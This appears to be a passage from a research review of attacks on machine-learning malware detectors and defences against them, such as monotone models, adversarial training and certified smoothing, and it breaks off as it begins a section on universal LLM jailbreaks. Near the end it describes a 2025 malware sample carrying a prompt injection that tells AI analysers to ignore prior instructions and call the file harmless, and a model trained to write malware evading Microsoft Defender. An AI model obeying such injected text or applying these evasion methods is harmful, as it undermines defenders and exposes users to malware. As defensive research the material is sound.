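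Microsoft also mentions the recent attack that used strings from a computer game, without naming Cylance, and calls its monotone models "key to preventing this type of attack", but it reports no test with those strings. The claim holds for the monotone models themselves if additions can only raise their features. Whether it holds for the whole product depends on how Microsoft combines its models. Under Incer and colleagues' rule, one alarm is enough to flag a file, but Microsoft uses another learned model to combine the scores. If the combining model lets a low score from an ordinary model offset a high one from a monotone model, harmless strings could still change the verdict.

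### Monotone models on features that can fall

Gimenez and colleagues worked out what the guarantee requires. They start from a set of edits that the attacker can make. A detector with feature procedure $\varphi$, score $f$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust if, whenever those edits can turn program $z$ into $z'$,

$$f(\varphi(z)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(z')) \ge \tau$$

In words, no permitted series of edits can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

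Their first proposition gives two conditions that together ensure that if a file $z$ scores above the threshold, any version $z'$ produced by permitted edits does too. The edits must never lower a feature, so $\varphi(z) \le \varphi(z')$, and the score must never fall when features rise, so $f(\varphi(z)) \le f(\varphi(z'))$.

Their second proposition runs the other way and says that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on some set of features. A simple way to see this is to use the verdict itself as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. No permitted edit can change a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0, so the feature can only rise, and flagging every file with a 1 is a monotone rule. (The published proof uses the score instead of the verdict and assumes that a robust detector's score never falls. Their definition is weaker, because it allows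 a score to drop as long as it stays above the threshold, but the argument works with verdicts.)

So if the designer finds the right features, monotonicity does not limit how accurate a robust detector can be. The proposition does not show how to find them, because the feature in its simple version is the finished detector.

Monotone weights give no protection if edits can lower the features. Suppose a monotone detector starts each file's score at −1.0 and adds 20 times the proportion of the file that is suspicious text. A 100 KB file with 10 KB of such text scores −1.0 + 20 × 0.10 = 1.0. If an attacker appends 300 KB of other content, the proportion falls to 2.5% and the score to −0.5, so the file passes even though none of the feature weights is negative. EMBER's features include several proportions of this kind.

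Gimenez and colleagues tested this with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, allowing one minute per attack. They compared EMBER's features with 40 they chose because attackers without the source code would struggle to lower them. In the table, "resisted" is the share of files that no attack got past the detector. The accuracy measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one.

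| Model | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: resisted | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Boosted decision trees, monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Neural network, monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On EMBER's features, the monotone trees did no better than the ordinary ones, and the difference between 73.5% and 75.0% is only three files. The monotone network did clearly worse than the ordinary one. Both monotone models were also less accurate.

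On the 40 selected features, the monotone models and the ordinary network resisted every attack. The random forest failed on only three files and was far more accurate than either monotone model, and Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise. The choice of features seems to have mattered more than the monotonicity constraint. Still, eight automated attacks with a minute each are a weak test, and the ordinary models have no guarantee against an attacker who studies them.

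#### Learning which features can only rise

Choosing the 40 features took expert knowledge, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn suitable ones from 1,033 examples of altered malware. Their system, ERDALT, puts an extra layer in front of a monotone network. The layer combines features so that none of the example edits lowers its output. For instance, replacing one Windows function with a near-identical one lowers one count and raises another. The layer can add the two counts, so the swap leaves the sum unchanged.

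ERDALT resisted 96.0% of the attacks on EMBER's features, with an AUC of 93.0%. A simpler method discarded every feature whose value had fallen in any example. After this selection, monotone trees resisted all the attacks with an AUC of 86.7%, and an ordinary random forest did so with an AUC of 95.2%.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is fully robust if an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program and the training examples cover all such changes. Neither condition is realistic for EMBER, because the same edit changes small files more than large ones and attackers can use edits that the examples don't include. They therefore describe ERDALT's robustness as supported only by experiments.

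### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection for Android apps. Many Android detectors record which of 10,000 features an app has, then add up a weight, or a list of numbers, for each feature present. Harmless features can defeat these detectors in two ways. They can cancel a number that signals malware, or many small signs of harmlessness can add up until they outweigh it.

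The alternative is to keep only the largest value, as MalConv does with its windows. If $v_j(s)$ is the $j$-th number the network assigns to feature $s$, an app with feature set $S$ gets

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} v_j(s), \qquad r_j(S \cup o) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\big) \ge r_j(S)$$

where $o$ is whatever the attacker adds. Suppose one malicious feature has the value 0.9 and the attacker adds four harmless ones at −0.3. Their sum is −0.3, but the maximum is still 0.9.

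Taking the maximum does not make a detector safe, because the last layer may count some of the rising numbers as evidence of harmlessness. Attackers fooled MalConv the same way. With an ordinary last layer, a white-box attack evaded the max-based detector on at least 96% of previously detected apps. MalSets prevents this by using non-negative weights in the last layer, so additions cannot lower the score. Its earlier layers can keep their negative weights, because each feature passes through them separately and added features cannot change the values of existing ones.

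#### Random harmless code

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about 10% of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could insert up to 100 pieces from a bank of harmless code like the one Pierazzi and colleagues had built. Herzog and colleagues calculated how the insertions would change each app's features without building the altered apps.

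The weakest attacker knew nothing about the features and inserted pieces at random until the app passed. This got an average of 62.3% of detected malware past the non-monotone detectors, with rates from 12.2% to 97.6% depending on the detector. An attacker with full access averaged 96.4%. None of the attacks got an app past a monotone detector.

Random code taken from harmless apps worked because it carries features that detectors associate with harmless apps. Random bytes carry almost none of these features and had almost no effect on MalConv. The 62.3% success rate comes from attacks in which every app got its own random pieces and the attacker saw a verdict after each one, so it does not measure a universal bypass. It does suggest that a fixed set of pieces would work on many apps without much searching.

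#### The cost in accuracy

Herzog and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of malware caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (adds up weights) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
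| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| Max-based, fixed checklist | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Max-based, any feature (MalSets when monotone) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, including several without protection, but its F1 score was about a fifth lower than that of its own unconstrained version. All the scores were low. If MalSets had equal precision and recall, about three in five of its alarms would be false and it would miss about three in five malicious apps, even without an attack.

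Part of MalSets' advantage comes from dropping the fixed feature list. New features appear constantly, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year. MalSets can use new features because it converts the text of any feature into numbers with a general language model. Using more features also shrinks a blind spot that every monotone detector has, which is that it cannot score malware higher than a harmless app that has all of the malware's visible features. With a list of 10,000 features, 32% of malware fell into this blind spot. The share was 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with all of them.

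Whether the constraint is worth this drawback depends on what else the defender does. When altered malware could end up among the 400 apps labelled each month, the unconstrained version of MalSets learned from it, and the white-box evasion rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. The unconstrained version's F1 score under attack was 36.7%, slightly below the 38.4% of MalSets. But analysts label the apps with the least decisive scores, and an attacker can keep adding code until an app's score is too clearly benign for it to be selected. Against that attacker, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to 30.3%, while that of MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

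### Attacks outside the guarantee

The monotone guarantee covers additions of any size, while certificates based on random deletion cover edits only up to a certain size. The monotone guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or hides a sign of malware. Herzog and colleagues call removal without loss of function an open problem, but attackers can avoid that problem by packing or encrypting the whole program. The resulting file no longer has all the original's features, so the proof does not apply.

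Fleshman and colleagues argue that a monotone detector is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to replace their easiest method with a harder one. The 2020 contest suggests the extra effort can be small, since a single carrier program got all 50 of Ceschin and Botacin's files past PEberus, including its monotone classifier.

A packed program still has to act when it runs, so a defender can apply the same constraint to its behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes this for logs of what a program does. Each new line in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so harmless-looking activity cannot hide earlier malicious activity. For the same reason, the detector can raise an alarm while the program is still running.

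Monotone detectors are also vulnerable to tampering with their training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add suspicious features to harmless apps that the vendor later uses for training. The detector might then learn to give those features less weight, and malware containing them could evade detection without any additions.

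## Adversarial training and certified limits on changes, 2018 to 2026

A monotone detector rules out attacks that only add content, but it is less accurate, and an attacker can still hide the signs of malware. Adversarial training and certified robustness are not limited to attacks that add content. In adversarial training, the defender adds altered malware to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise it. Certified robustness gives a proof, or certificate, that no change up to a stated size can alter the detector's verdict on a file.

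### Attacking, relabelling and retraining

Labaca-Castro and colleagues' training on universal sequences of edits is one form of adversarial training. The general method has four steps:

1. Train a detector on ordinary labelled files.
2. Alter the malicious training files until some of them get past the detector.
3. Label those versions as malicious, add them to the training data and retrain.
4. Attack the new detector, and repeat until the attacks stop working.

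The aim is to find model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{T \in S(z_i)} L\big(f_\theta(T(z_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $S(z_i)$ is the set of changes an attacker can make to file $z_i$, $y_i$ is the file's correct label, and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong verdict. The inner maximum is the penalty under the most damaging change in that set. Nobody can compute it for real programs, so the defender runs an automated attack and uses the most damaging change it finds. The protection depends on how good that attack is and which changes it can make.

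In 2018 Al-Dujaili and colleagues adversarially trained neural networks on lists of imported functions, with simulated attackers who could only add imports. The training did not cover an attacker who packs the program to hide its imports.

Lucas and colleagues applied adversarial training to byte-level networks in 2023. They trained on weak versions of three attacks, which replace instructions with equivalent ones, move code elsewhere, or add bytes. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports that this cut the attacks' success rate from 90% to 5% but made training 8 to 12 times longer. A network trained this way takes no longer to scan a file. The 5% rate does not carry over to other attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized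 Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 work as evidence that adversarial training fails against strong attacks not used in training.

### Hardening a commercial model

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, worked on a model from a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, so it is not a static detector.

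Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to attack by editing these reports. It could add entries of any kind and replace most of them, for example by renaming a file wherever the report mentioned it, but it could not remove any. They edited the reports directly because rebuilding and running the malware after every change would have taken years instead of about 45 hours. They checked by hand on a few real programs that such changes were possible.

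After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch against the finished model. This is a better test than reusing the old agent, because the model had already been trained on that agent's attacks. The table gives attack success rates against the version that separates malware from harmless programs.

| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
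| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial, with changes calculated from gradients | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, with changes a real program could make | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The average report had about 1,000 entries, so the attacker's allowance for changes was large relative to the report's size. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. The gradient method hardly helped the defender, probably because many of the changes it calculated in feature space do not correspond to any possible program.

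Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a share $p$ of attacks if the best possible agent succeeds on a share $1-p$. The agent's success rate therefore measures robustness only if the agent is the best possible one, so the 0% result is good experimental evidence but not a certificate. The result also covers only the changes on their list, on three malware families that they ran without an internet connection. They warn that adversarial training can make a model weaker against attacks it was not trained on, and recommend training on exactly the changes a real attacker could make.

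### One round or several

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, measured how much repeated rounds of attack and retraining matter. They call their method bilevel optimisation because the defender's problem contains the attacker's. They trained one random forest on EMBER's features for each of three malware families, and attacked the forests with the bandit method of Song and colleagues. In each round, the defender retrained on all the altered files found so far.

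| Malware family | Evasion without defence | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The middle column roughly represents a vendor that retrains once after somebody publishes a bypass. Retraining once made almost no difference for DCRat, where the attacker got all 155 files in the batch past the detector in three successive rounds before the attack stopped working. For Strab, the number of new evasive files fell from 118 to 25, then rose to 99 before dropping to one, so a single round with few new evasive files is not a reliable sign that the defender can stop retraining.

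The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, so the 1.9% is one file. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of queries per successful attack on Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure comes from that one file. Each detector also had the easy task of separating one known family from harmless programs. The test set is too small to measure false alarms at the 0.1% rate that vendors want.

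MalGAN, by contrast, recovered after every round of retraining. This may be because it could add any number of imports, while the bandit chooses among edits to working files and may run out of useful ones. Jurečková and colleagues tested the final detectors only against the attack used in training. An attacker with another kind of edit, such as a new carrier program, might do much better.

### From a vote to a proof

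A certificate covers every change within its limit, including changes that nobody has thought of. Most certificates for malware detectors come from randomised smoothing, in which a detector classifies many corrupted copies of a file and takes a vote. *RS-Del*, by Huang, Marchant and colleagues, applies it to MalConv in four steps:

1. **Corrupt.** Make about 1,000 copies of the file and delete each byte of each copy at random, with a fixed probability $p$. At $p = 99.5\%$, a copy of a 1 MB file keeps about 5 KB.
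2. **Classify.** Run a network on every copy, after training it on files damaged in the same way.
3. **Vote.** Flag the file if the share of copies that the network calls malicious is at least one half.
4. **Bound.** Calculate how far an attacker could lower that share.

The bound rests on a simple observation. An edit can affect the vote of a copy only if at least one of the edited bytes survives the deletion. If the attacker edits $r$ bytes, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$, so at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes can change. If the malicious share was $\mu$ before the attack, the share afterwards satisfies

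$$\mu' \ge \mu - (1 - p^r)$$

With $p = 0.995$ and 100 edited bytes, $p^r$ is about 0.61. If every copy of the original counted as malicious, at least 61% of the copies of the altered file still do, so the file stays flagged. The limit $r$ is an edit distance, the number of single bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. The certificate holds only with high probability because the detector estimates $\mu$ from a sample.

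Huang and colleagues tested several deletion rates on two collections of files.

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public files | none | 98.9% | no certificate |
| Public files | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Public files | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Public files | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| Files from VirusTotal | none | 98.9% | no certificate |
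| Files from VirusTotal | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| Files from VirusTotal | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The VirusTotal figures are probably the better guide to practice, because the harmless files in the public collection came from one Windows machine with extra software installed, a source that Raff and colleagues had warned about. On the VirusTotal files, a certificate for 68 bytes lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

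A better network would hardly raise the certified sizes, because $p^r$ must stay above one half even if every copy votes malicious. At $p = 0.995$, that limits the size to 138 bytes, and the median was already 137. Flagging a file on a smaller share of votes helps more, and raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. It also makes verdicts on harmless files easier to change, but attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged.

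### Voting by chunks

Random deletion accounts for edits scattered anywhere in a file, but attackers usually add only one or a few blocks. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues, uses this by splitting a file into fixed pieces, classifying each separately and combining the verdicts. The method is called de-randomised smoothing because it can check every piece instead of sampling random copies, so its certificate does not depend on chance. Huang and colleagues object that the certificate covers only attacks that overwrite part of a file, whereas many published attacks insert or move content.

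Gibert and colleagues extended the scheme to insertions, which would normally shift everything after them and change the contents of later chunks. Their detector first pads the headers and each section to a whole number of chunks, so that the original chunks keep their contents.

Suppose a malicious file of 51,200 bytes fills 100 chunks of 512 bytes, and the network calls 80 of them malicious and 20 harmless. In the worst case, every chunk that the attacker adds counts as harmless. After 60 added chunks the vote is 80 to 80, and the detector treats a tie as malicious. The 61st chunk would get the file past. The general rule, for an addition of $b$ bytes and chunks of $c$ bytes, is

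$$n_{\text{mal}} \ge n_{\text{harmless}} + \lceil b/c \rceil + 1$$

The extra 1 allows for additions that do not line up with the chunks. The file is therefore certified against 59 added chunks, or about 30 KB. Overwriting is more damaging because each altered chunk removes a malicious vote and adds a harmless one, so the certificate for overwriting a single block covers only 29 chunks, or about 15 KB.

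These limits are more than a hundred times as large as those from random deletion, and accuracy fell only slightly on the test files. MalConv's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.1% with 512-byte chunks. The accuracy of AvastConv, a deeper network, fell from 98.7% to 96.2% on the test files but from 98.4% to 86.9% on a separate validation set, so the loss may vary more than it did on the test files.

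Gibert and colleagues also attacked three versions of MalConv with 500 malicious files. The table shows the share that each version still detected.

| Attack | Unprotected | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in gaps | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% |
| Harmless sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% |
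| Several methods combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% |

The comparison may understate how well random deletion works. Gibert and colleagues write that they deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. Unless 3% was meant to be the share of bytes kept, the detector Gibert and colleagues tested was much weaker than the published one.

### The 60 KB of game text

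Skylight's addition to malware was about 60 KB, over 400 times the 137 bytes that random deletion certified. The same method cannot close that gap. For $p^r$ to stay above one half at 60,000 bytes, the detector would have to delete all but about 12 bytes of every million, leaving too little for any network to recognise malware.

With chunk voting, the effect of adding 60 KB depends on the size of the malicious file. In the example above, 60 KB adds 118 chunks, and if the network classifies them all as harmless, the file passes by 138 votes to 80. Gibert and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of files that the detector classifies correctly and can certify, for additions of different sizes relative to the original file. The following figures for MalConv with 512-byte chunks correspond to an addition of 60 KB.

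| Size of the original file | 60 KB as a share of it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 KB | 10% | 94.9% |
| 120 KB | 50% | 85.6% |
| 67 KB | 90% | 43.1% |
| 60 KB | 100% | 0% |

These rates are averages over files of up to 1 MB, so they are only a rough guide to any particular file size. Skylight also added its strings several times, and an attacker could add more. GAMMA can make a file more than ten times as large, which is far more than any of these certificates covers. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their tests detection fell sharply once the additions were as large as the original file.

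Neither method would have worked with Cylance's engine without a redesign. The engine extracted its features from the whole file, and a 512-byte fragment would presumably have contained little for it to measure.

Gimenez and colleagues are right that limits on the size of a change mean little against padding, but some attacks change few bytes. The attack on MalConv that overwrote the DOS header changed fewer than 64. On the public files, Huang and colleagues classified 91% correctly with a certificate for any change of up to 128 bytes, so the DOS header attack would almost certainly fail on those files however long the attacker searched. They also found that 83% of the matches made by a widely used set of hand-written detection rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so changes of this size can matter to real attackers.

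Certificates for larger changes would be more useful alongside a limit on the data after a file's end, like the one in PEberus. If a detector combined chunk voting with such a limit, many additions would either fall within the certificate or exceed the limit. Some harmless programs carry a lot of extra data, so the vendor would have to accept some false alarms or set the limit high. An attacker could also put the content in sections that look like part of the program.

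The monotone guarantee holds however much content is added, but it depends on the details of the network. Gibert and colleagues say that the non-negative MalConv in the 2019 evasion contest was faulty because it ended in a softmax, a function that compares a malicious output with a harmless one. Added content could raise the harmless output and so lower the malware score, even without negative weights. This may explain better than the padding symbol why harmless strings fooled that model.

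Smoothing is also limited by the computation it needs, which Chaudhary and Doppalpudi put at 4 to 22 times that of an ordinary detector. They propose a faster defence that applies extra checks only to files on which the model is unsure. It takes 1.76 times as long as an undefended model, but it gives no certificate, and they tested it only on altered feature vectors, not on working files. Research on smoothing continued with *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), which compared a smoothed classifier with its unsmoothed version on clean and artificially noisy inputs.

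## Commercial products and real attackers, 2019 to 2026

In most of the experiments above, one model scored each file, and an attack counted as successful if the score fell below the threshold. Commercial products combine several kinds of detection, and criminals may use simpler methods than researchers do.

### Layers around the model

A typical antivirus product checks a file several times. It compares the file with its signatures and may look up its reputation, such as how many customers have already run it. A static model on the customer's computer scores the file's contents. The product can also query the vendor's servers, which hold data about files on other machines. If the file runs, another component monitors its behaviour and can stop it. Kaspersky describes a product of this kind, in which human analysts decide the most ambiguous cases.

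Malware has to get past all these layers, so its chance of success is

$$P(\text{gets through}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{other layers miss} \mid \text{model misses})$$

Suppose that adding harmless text raises the share of malware the model misses from 10% to 85%, and that the other layers stop 70% of whatever the model misses. The share that gets past every layer then rises from 3% to 25.5%, so more than eight times as much malware gets through even though the other layers work as well as before.

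The 70% figure holds only if the other layers work independently of the model. Behaviour monitoring is mostly independent, because adding text to a program doesn't change what it does. Signatures and rules help less if the model can override them, as Cylance's chief scientist said its model could.

Layered defenses can also hide from attackers why an attempt failed. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the four layers of Facebook's spam detection. The upper layers block large-scale activity, including repeated test queries, and few events reach the deep network at the bottom. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action led to a block. The automated searches described above need a prompt verdict on every attempt.

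Antivirus vendors cannot easily hide their models from attackers. Uploading every file to the vendor's servers for scanning would reveal the least, but Kaspersky says that legal restrictions and the volume of data rule this out. Products therefore often compute a file's features on the customer's computer and send only those to the server. An attacker can work out which features are used by examining the software, and can get a verdict on any file by scanning it.

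### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

In *How to Confuse Antimalware Neural Networks* (2021), Kaspersky attacked a static network that it had built to resemble the one in its product. It trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them harmless, and set the detection threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. At that threshold, the network caught about 60% of the malware that the full product detected. Even without an attack, the product's other layers had to catch the remaining 40%.

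The network measured a file's headers and sections and recorded its text strings in a Bloom filter, a long row of zeros in which each string switches a few positions to 1. Adding strings can switch more positions to 1 but cannot switch any back to 0.

Kaspersky used gradients to choose what to add to the files and did not change their existing sections. The table gives the share of previously detected files that the network then failed to detect.

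| What the attacker adds | Files that pass |
|---|---|
| Sections and strings chosen for each file | about 89% |
| Only strings, chosen for each file | 80% |
| Only sections, chosen for each file | about 73% |
| One average section for all files | 17% |
| An average section for each of several groups | 25–30% |

Kaspersky concluded that no universal section existed for this network, but its test was crude. It averaged the sections that had worked on individual files instead of searching for one that worked on many. Averaging can lose what made each section effective, since the average of a section with highly repetitive bytes and one with nearly random bytes is neither repetitive nor random.

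The average sections also left out strings, the most effective single addition. Kaspersky noticed that its attack set some of the same Bloom filter positions in many files, which suggests that a fixed set of strings might have worked much better than 17%, but Kaspersky doesn't report trying one. The Cylance bypass used strings, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether the same approach would have worked on Kaspersky's network.

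The attack changed the files' feature values, within limits meant to keep them realistic. Kaspersky switched on individual string positions without finding strings that would activate them, and says this made almost no difference.

Kaspersky then assumed that the attacker knew the features but not the network. It trained substitute networks of other sizes on new files labelled with verdicts from either the full product or the original network. Attacks built against the substitutes worked about as well on the original, and sometimes better, although they took more steps. Suciu and colleagues had found that changes hardly transferred between their two MalConv networks, but Kaspersky's substitutes shared the target's features and could learn from its verdicts. Moving the network to a server would therefore protect it very little if customers' computers still calculated the features.

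Most of the defences Kaspersky tried failed, including training a second network on the first one's scores and adding random sections and strings to the training files. Scoring each file several times with parts of the network randomly switched off worked better, because the scores of altered files varied more. This method could identify half of the altered malware while wrongly flagging about 10% of the unaltered malware as altered. Kaspersky does not give the rate of such errors for harmless programs, which would determine whether a vendor could use it. Kaspersky recommends monotone networks against added content but reports no test of them.

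### Evidence that criminals use these attacks

The published accounts from Skylight, BlackBerry and the CERT Coordination Center describe tests of the Cylance bypass but document no criminal use of it. That is weak evidence that nobody used it, because anyone could use the strings after Skylight published them, and a victim whose antivirus raised no alarm would have little reason to look for game text in a file. A vendor could check by searching its malware collection for the game's text in files other than the game.

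Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a model. Their search could only find incidents that someone had recognised and reported.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* examines cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, mainly from a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, including some on products in use. Raff and colleagues say it is unclear who would want to carry out those attacks in practice.

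### Phishing pages that a deployed detector did not block

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages came so close to its decision boundary that analysts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data, so the detector probably failed on them without any deliberate attack on the model.

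The researchers examined a small part of the rest and published 100 phishing pages. The phishers had used simple tricks known for decades, such as blurring a logo or adding a pattern to the background. The pages contained no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a detector works at a company it calls Sigma. The detector compares a page's appearance with that of known brands' websites and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. It blocks the page if the confidence is high and lets it through if the confidence is low. Pages in between go to a queue for analysts, and users can still open them.

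A collection of uncertain cases is likely to miss the most successful attacks. If a phisher had optimised a page until the detector gave it a low phishing score, the page would have passed without entering the queue. Even among the queued pages, a blurred logo looks much the same whether the phisher guessed the right amount of blur or calculated it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

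A phishing page that gets past the detector must also fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past Sigma's detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everybody, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as phishing.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, each with 235 people who knew what they were looking for. Participants recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Of four changes the researchers made to phishing pages, only adding typing errors made the pages easier to recognise.

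Phishers may therefore lose victims when they alter a page to fool a model. Malware authors who add text to a file do not have this problem, because the victim never sees the text.

### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker's time matters more than the number of queries, the usual measure of an attack's effort. They re-examined the 2021 phishing contest and found that the winning team, which used only 320 queries, was the last to submit. The third-place team submitted first, using 608 queries. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the subject.

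Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers presented at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, argued in a post that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce that calculating an attack takes few resources compared with building a tool whose attacks vary enough to have no obvious feature in common. A universal bypass saves the attacker this work, but it repeats the same content, which the defender can look for.

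*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that elaborate defences are not worthwhile for systems that detect intrusions from network traffic. Its reasons are that real attackers cannot see the gradients of such a system, that outsiders cannot easily query it, and that the most practical attacks make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. The first two reasons apply much less to antivirus software, which attackers can install and test themselves.

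*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) instead argues that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best, which is the same kind of search without the gradients. The study assumes this would work against its target, and the black-box attacks described earlier suggest that it often would.

Neither the Cylance bypass nor the padding of spam with innocent words depended on gradients. The evidence that criminals prefer simple tricks is therefore a reason to take additive attacks more seriously than the optimised attacks that most of the research literature studies.

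### Malware that every product missed at first

EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first, which is better evidence that real malware gets past many products at once. Joyce and colleagues believe this is the first collection of its kind. They gathered the dataset between September 2023 and December 2024. It covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, and the missed files equal about 0.2% of that total.

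The files do not show why the products missed them. Some authors may have tested their malware against antivirus products until none detected it, and others may have written something new. Packing would also explain some of the misses. The count is not evidence that anyone targeted a learned model.

The set leaves out malware that nobody has ever identified, so it may understate how often every product fails. But a product that missed a file on VirusTotal might still have stopped it on a customer's computer, where the product could watch the file run.

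### Two cases from 2025

In early June 2025 somebody anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal from the Netherlands. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained text telling any AI model that examined it to ignore its earlier instructions. Security companies had begun to use language models to help analyse malware, and the text was apparently meant to make such a model declare the program harmless. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a language model is supposed to analyse.

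The attempt failed against the models Check Point used to demonstrate it. The program seemed unfinished. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025), parts of the code did not work properly, and the program displayed information about the computer that malware would normally send to its operator. Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment or a separate component, and could only speculate about the author's motives. The case shows that somebody had the idea, but not that criminals were using it on victims.

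Unlike the game text in the Cylance case, this text could only work if a model read it and obeyed.

The other case involved a whole security product for organisations, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. Outflank, a company that simulates attacks for its customers, trained a fairly small language model to write malicious programs that evade it. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) reports that the model's programs worked and could get past the product. Tom's Hardware (2025), citing the trade publication Dark Reading, puts the success rate at about 8%.

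Whether 8% is low depends on how freely the attacker can retry. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 90% chance in 28. Against a real organisation, failed attempts would probably raise alarms first. An attacker with a private copy of the product could find and discard the failures before attacking, but only if the copy behaved like the victim's.

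Training the model took about three months and $1,500 to $1,600, according to Windows Central (2025). The specialist's time must have cost far more than the computing, as Berlin would have expected. The model is also the opposite of a universal bypass, because it writes a new program each time instead of adding the same content to existing ones. A vendor's signature for one program will not stop the next unless the two have something in common.

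## Universal jailbreaks and what they share with the antivirus case, 2023 to 2026

Outflank trained its own model to write malware, but most people who want dangerous help from a language model have to ask one that a company runs and has trained to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable prompting strategy that works for most of the requests the model should refuse. It is the counterpart of the game text that got most malware past Cylance's engine.

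Zou and colleagues started the automated search for universal jailbreaks in 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program found meaningless-looking text that made models comply with many different requests when it was added to the end of each one.

### How developers measure one

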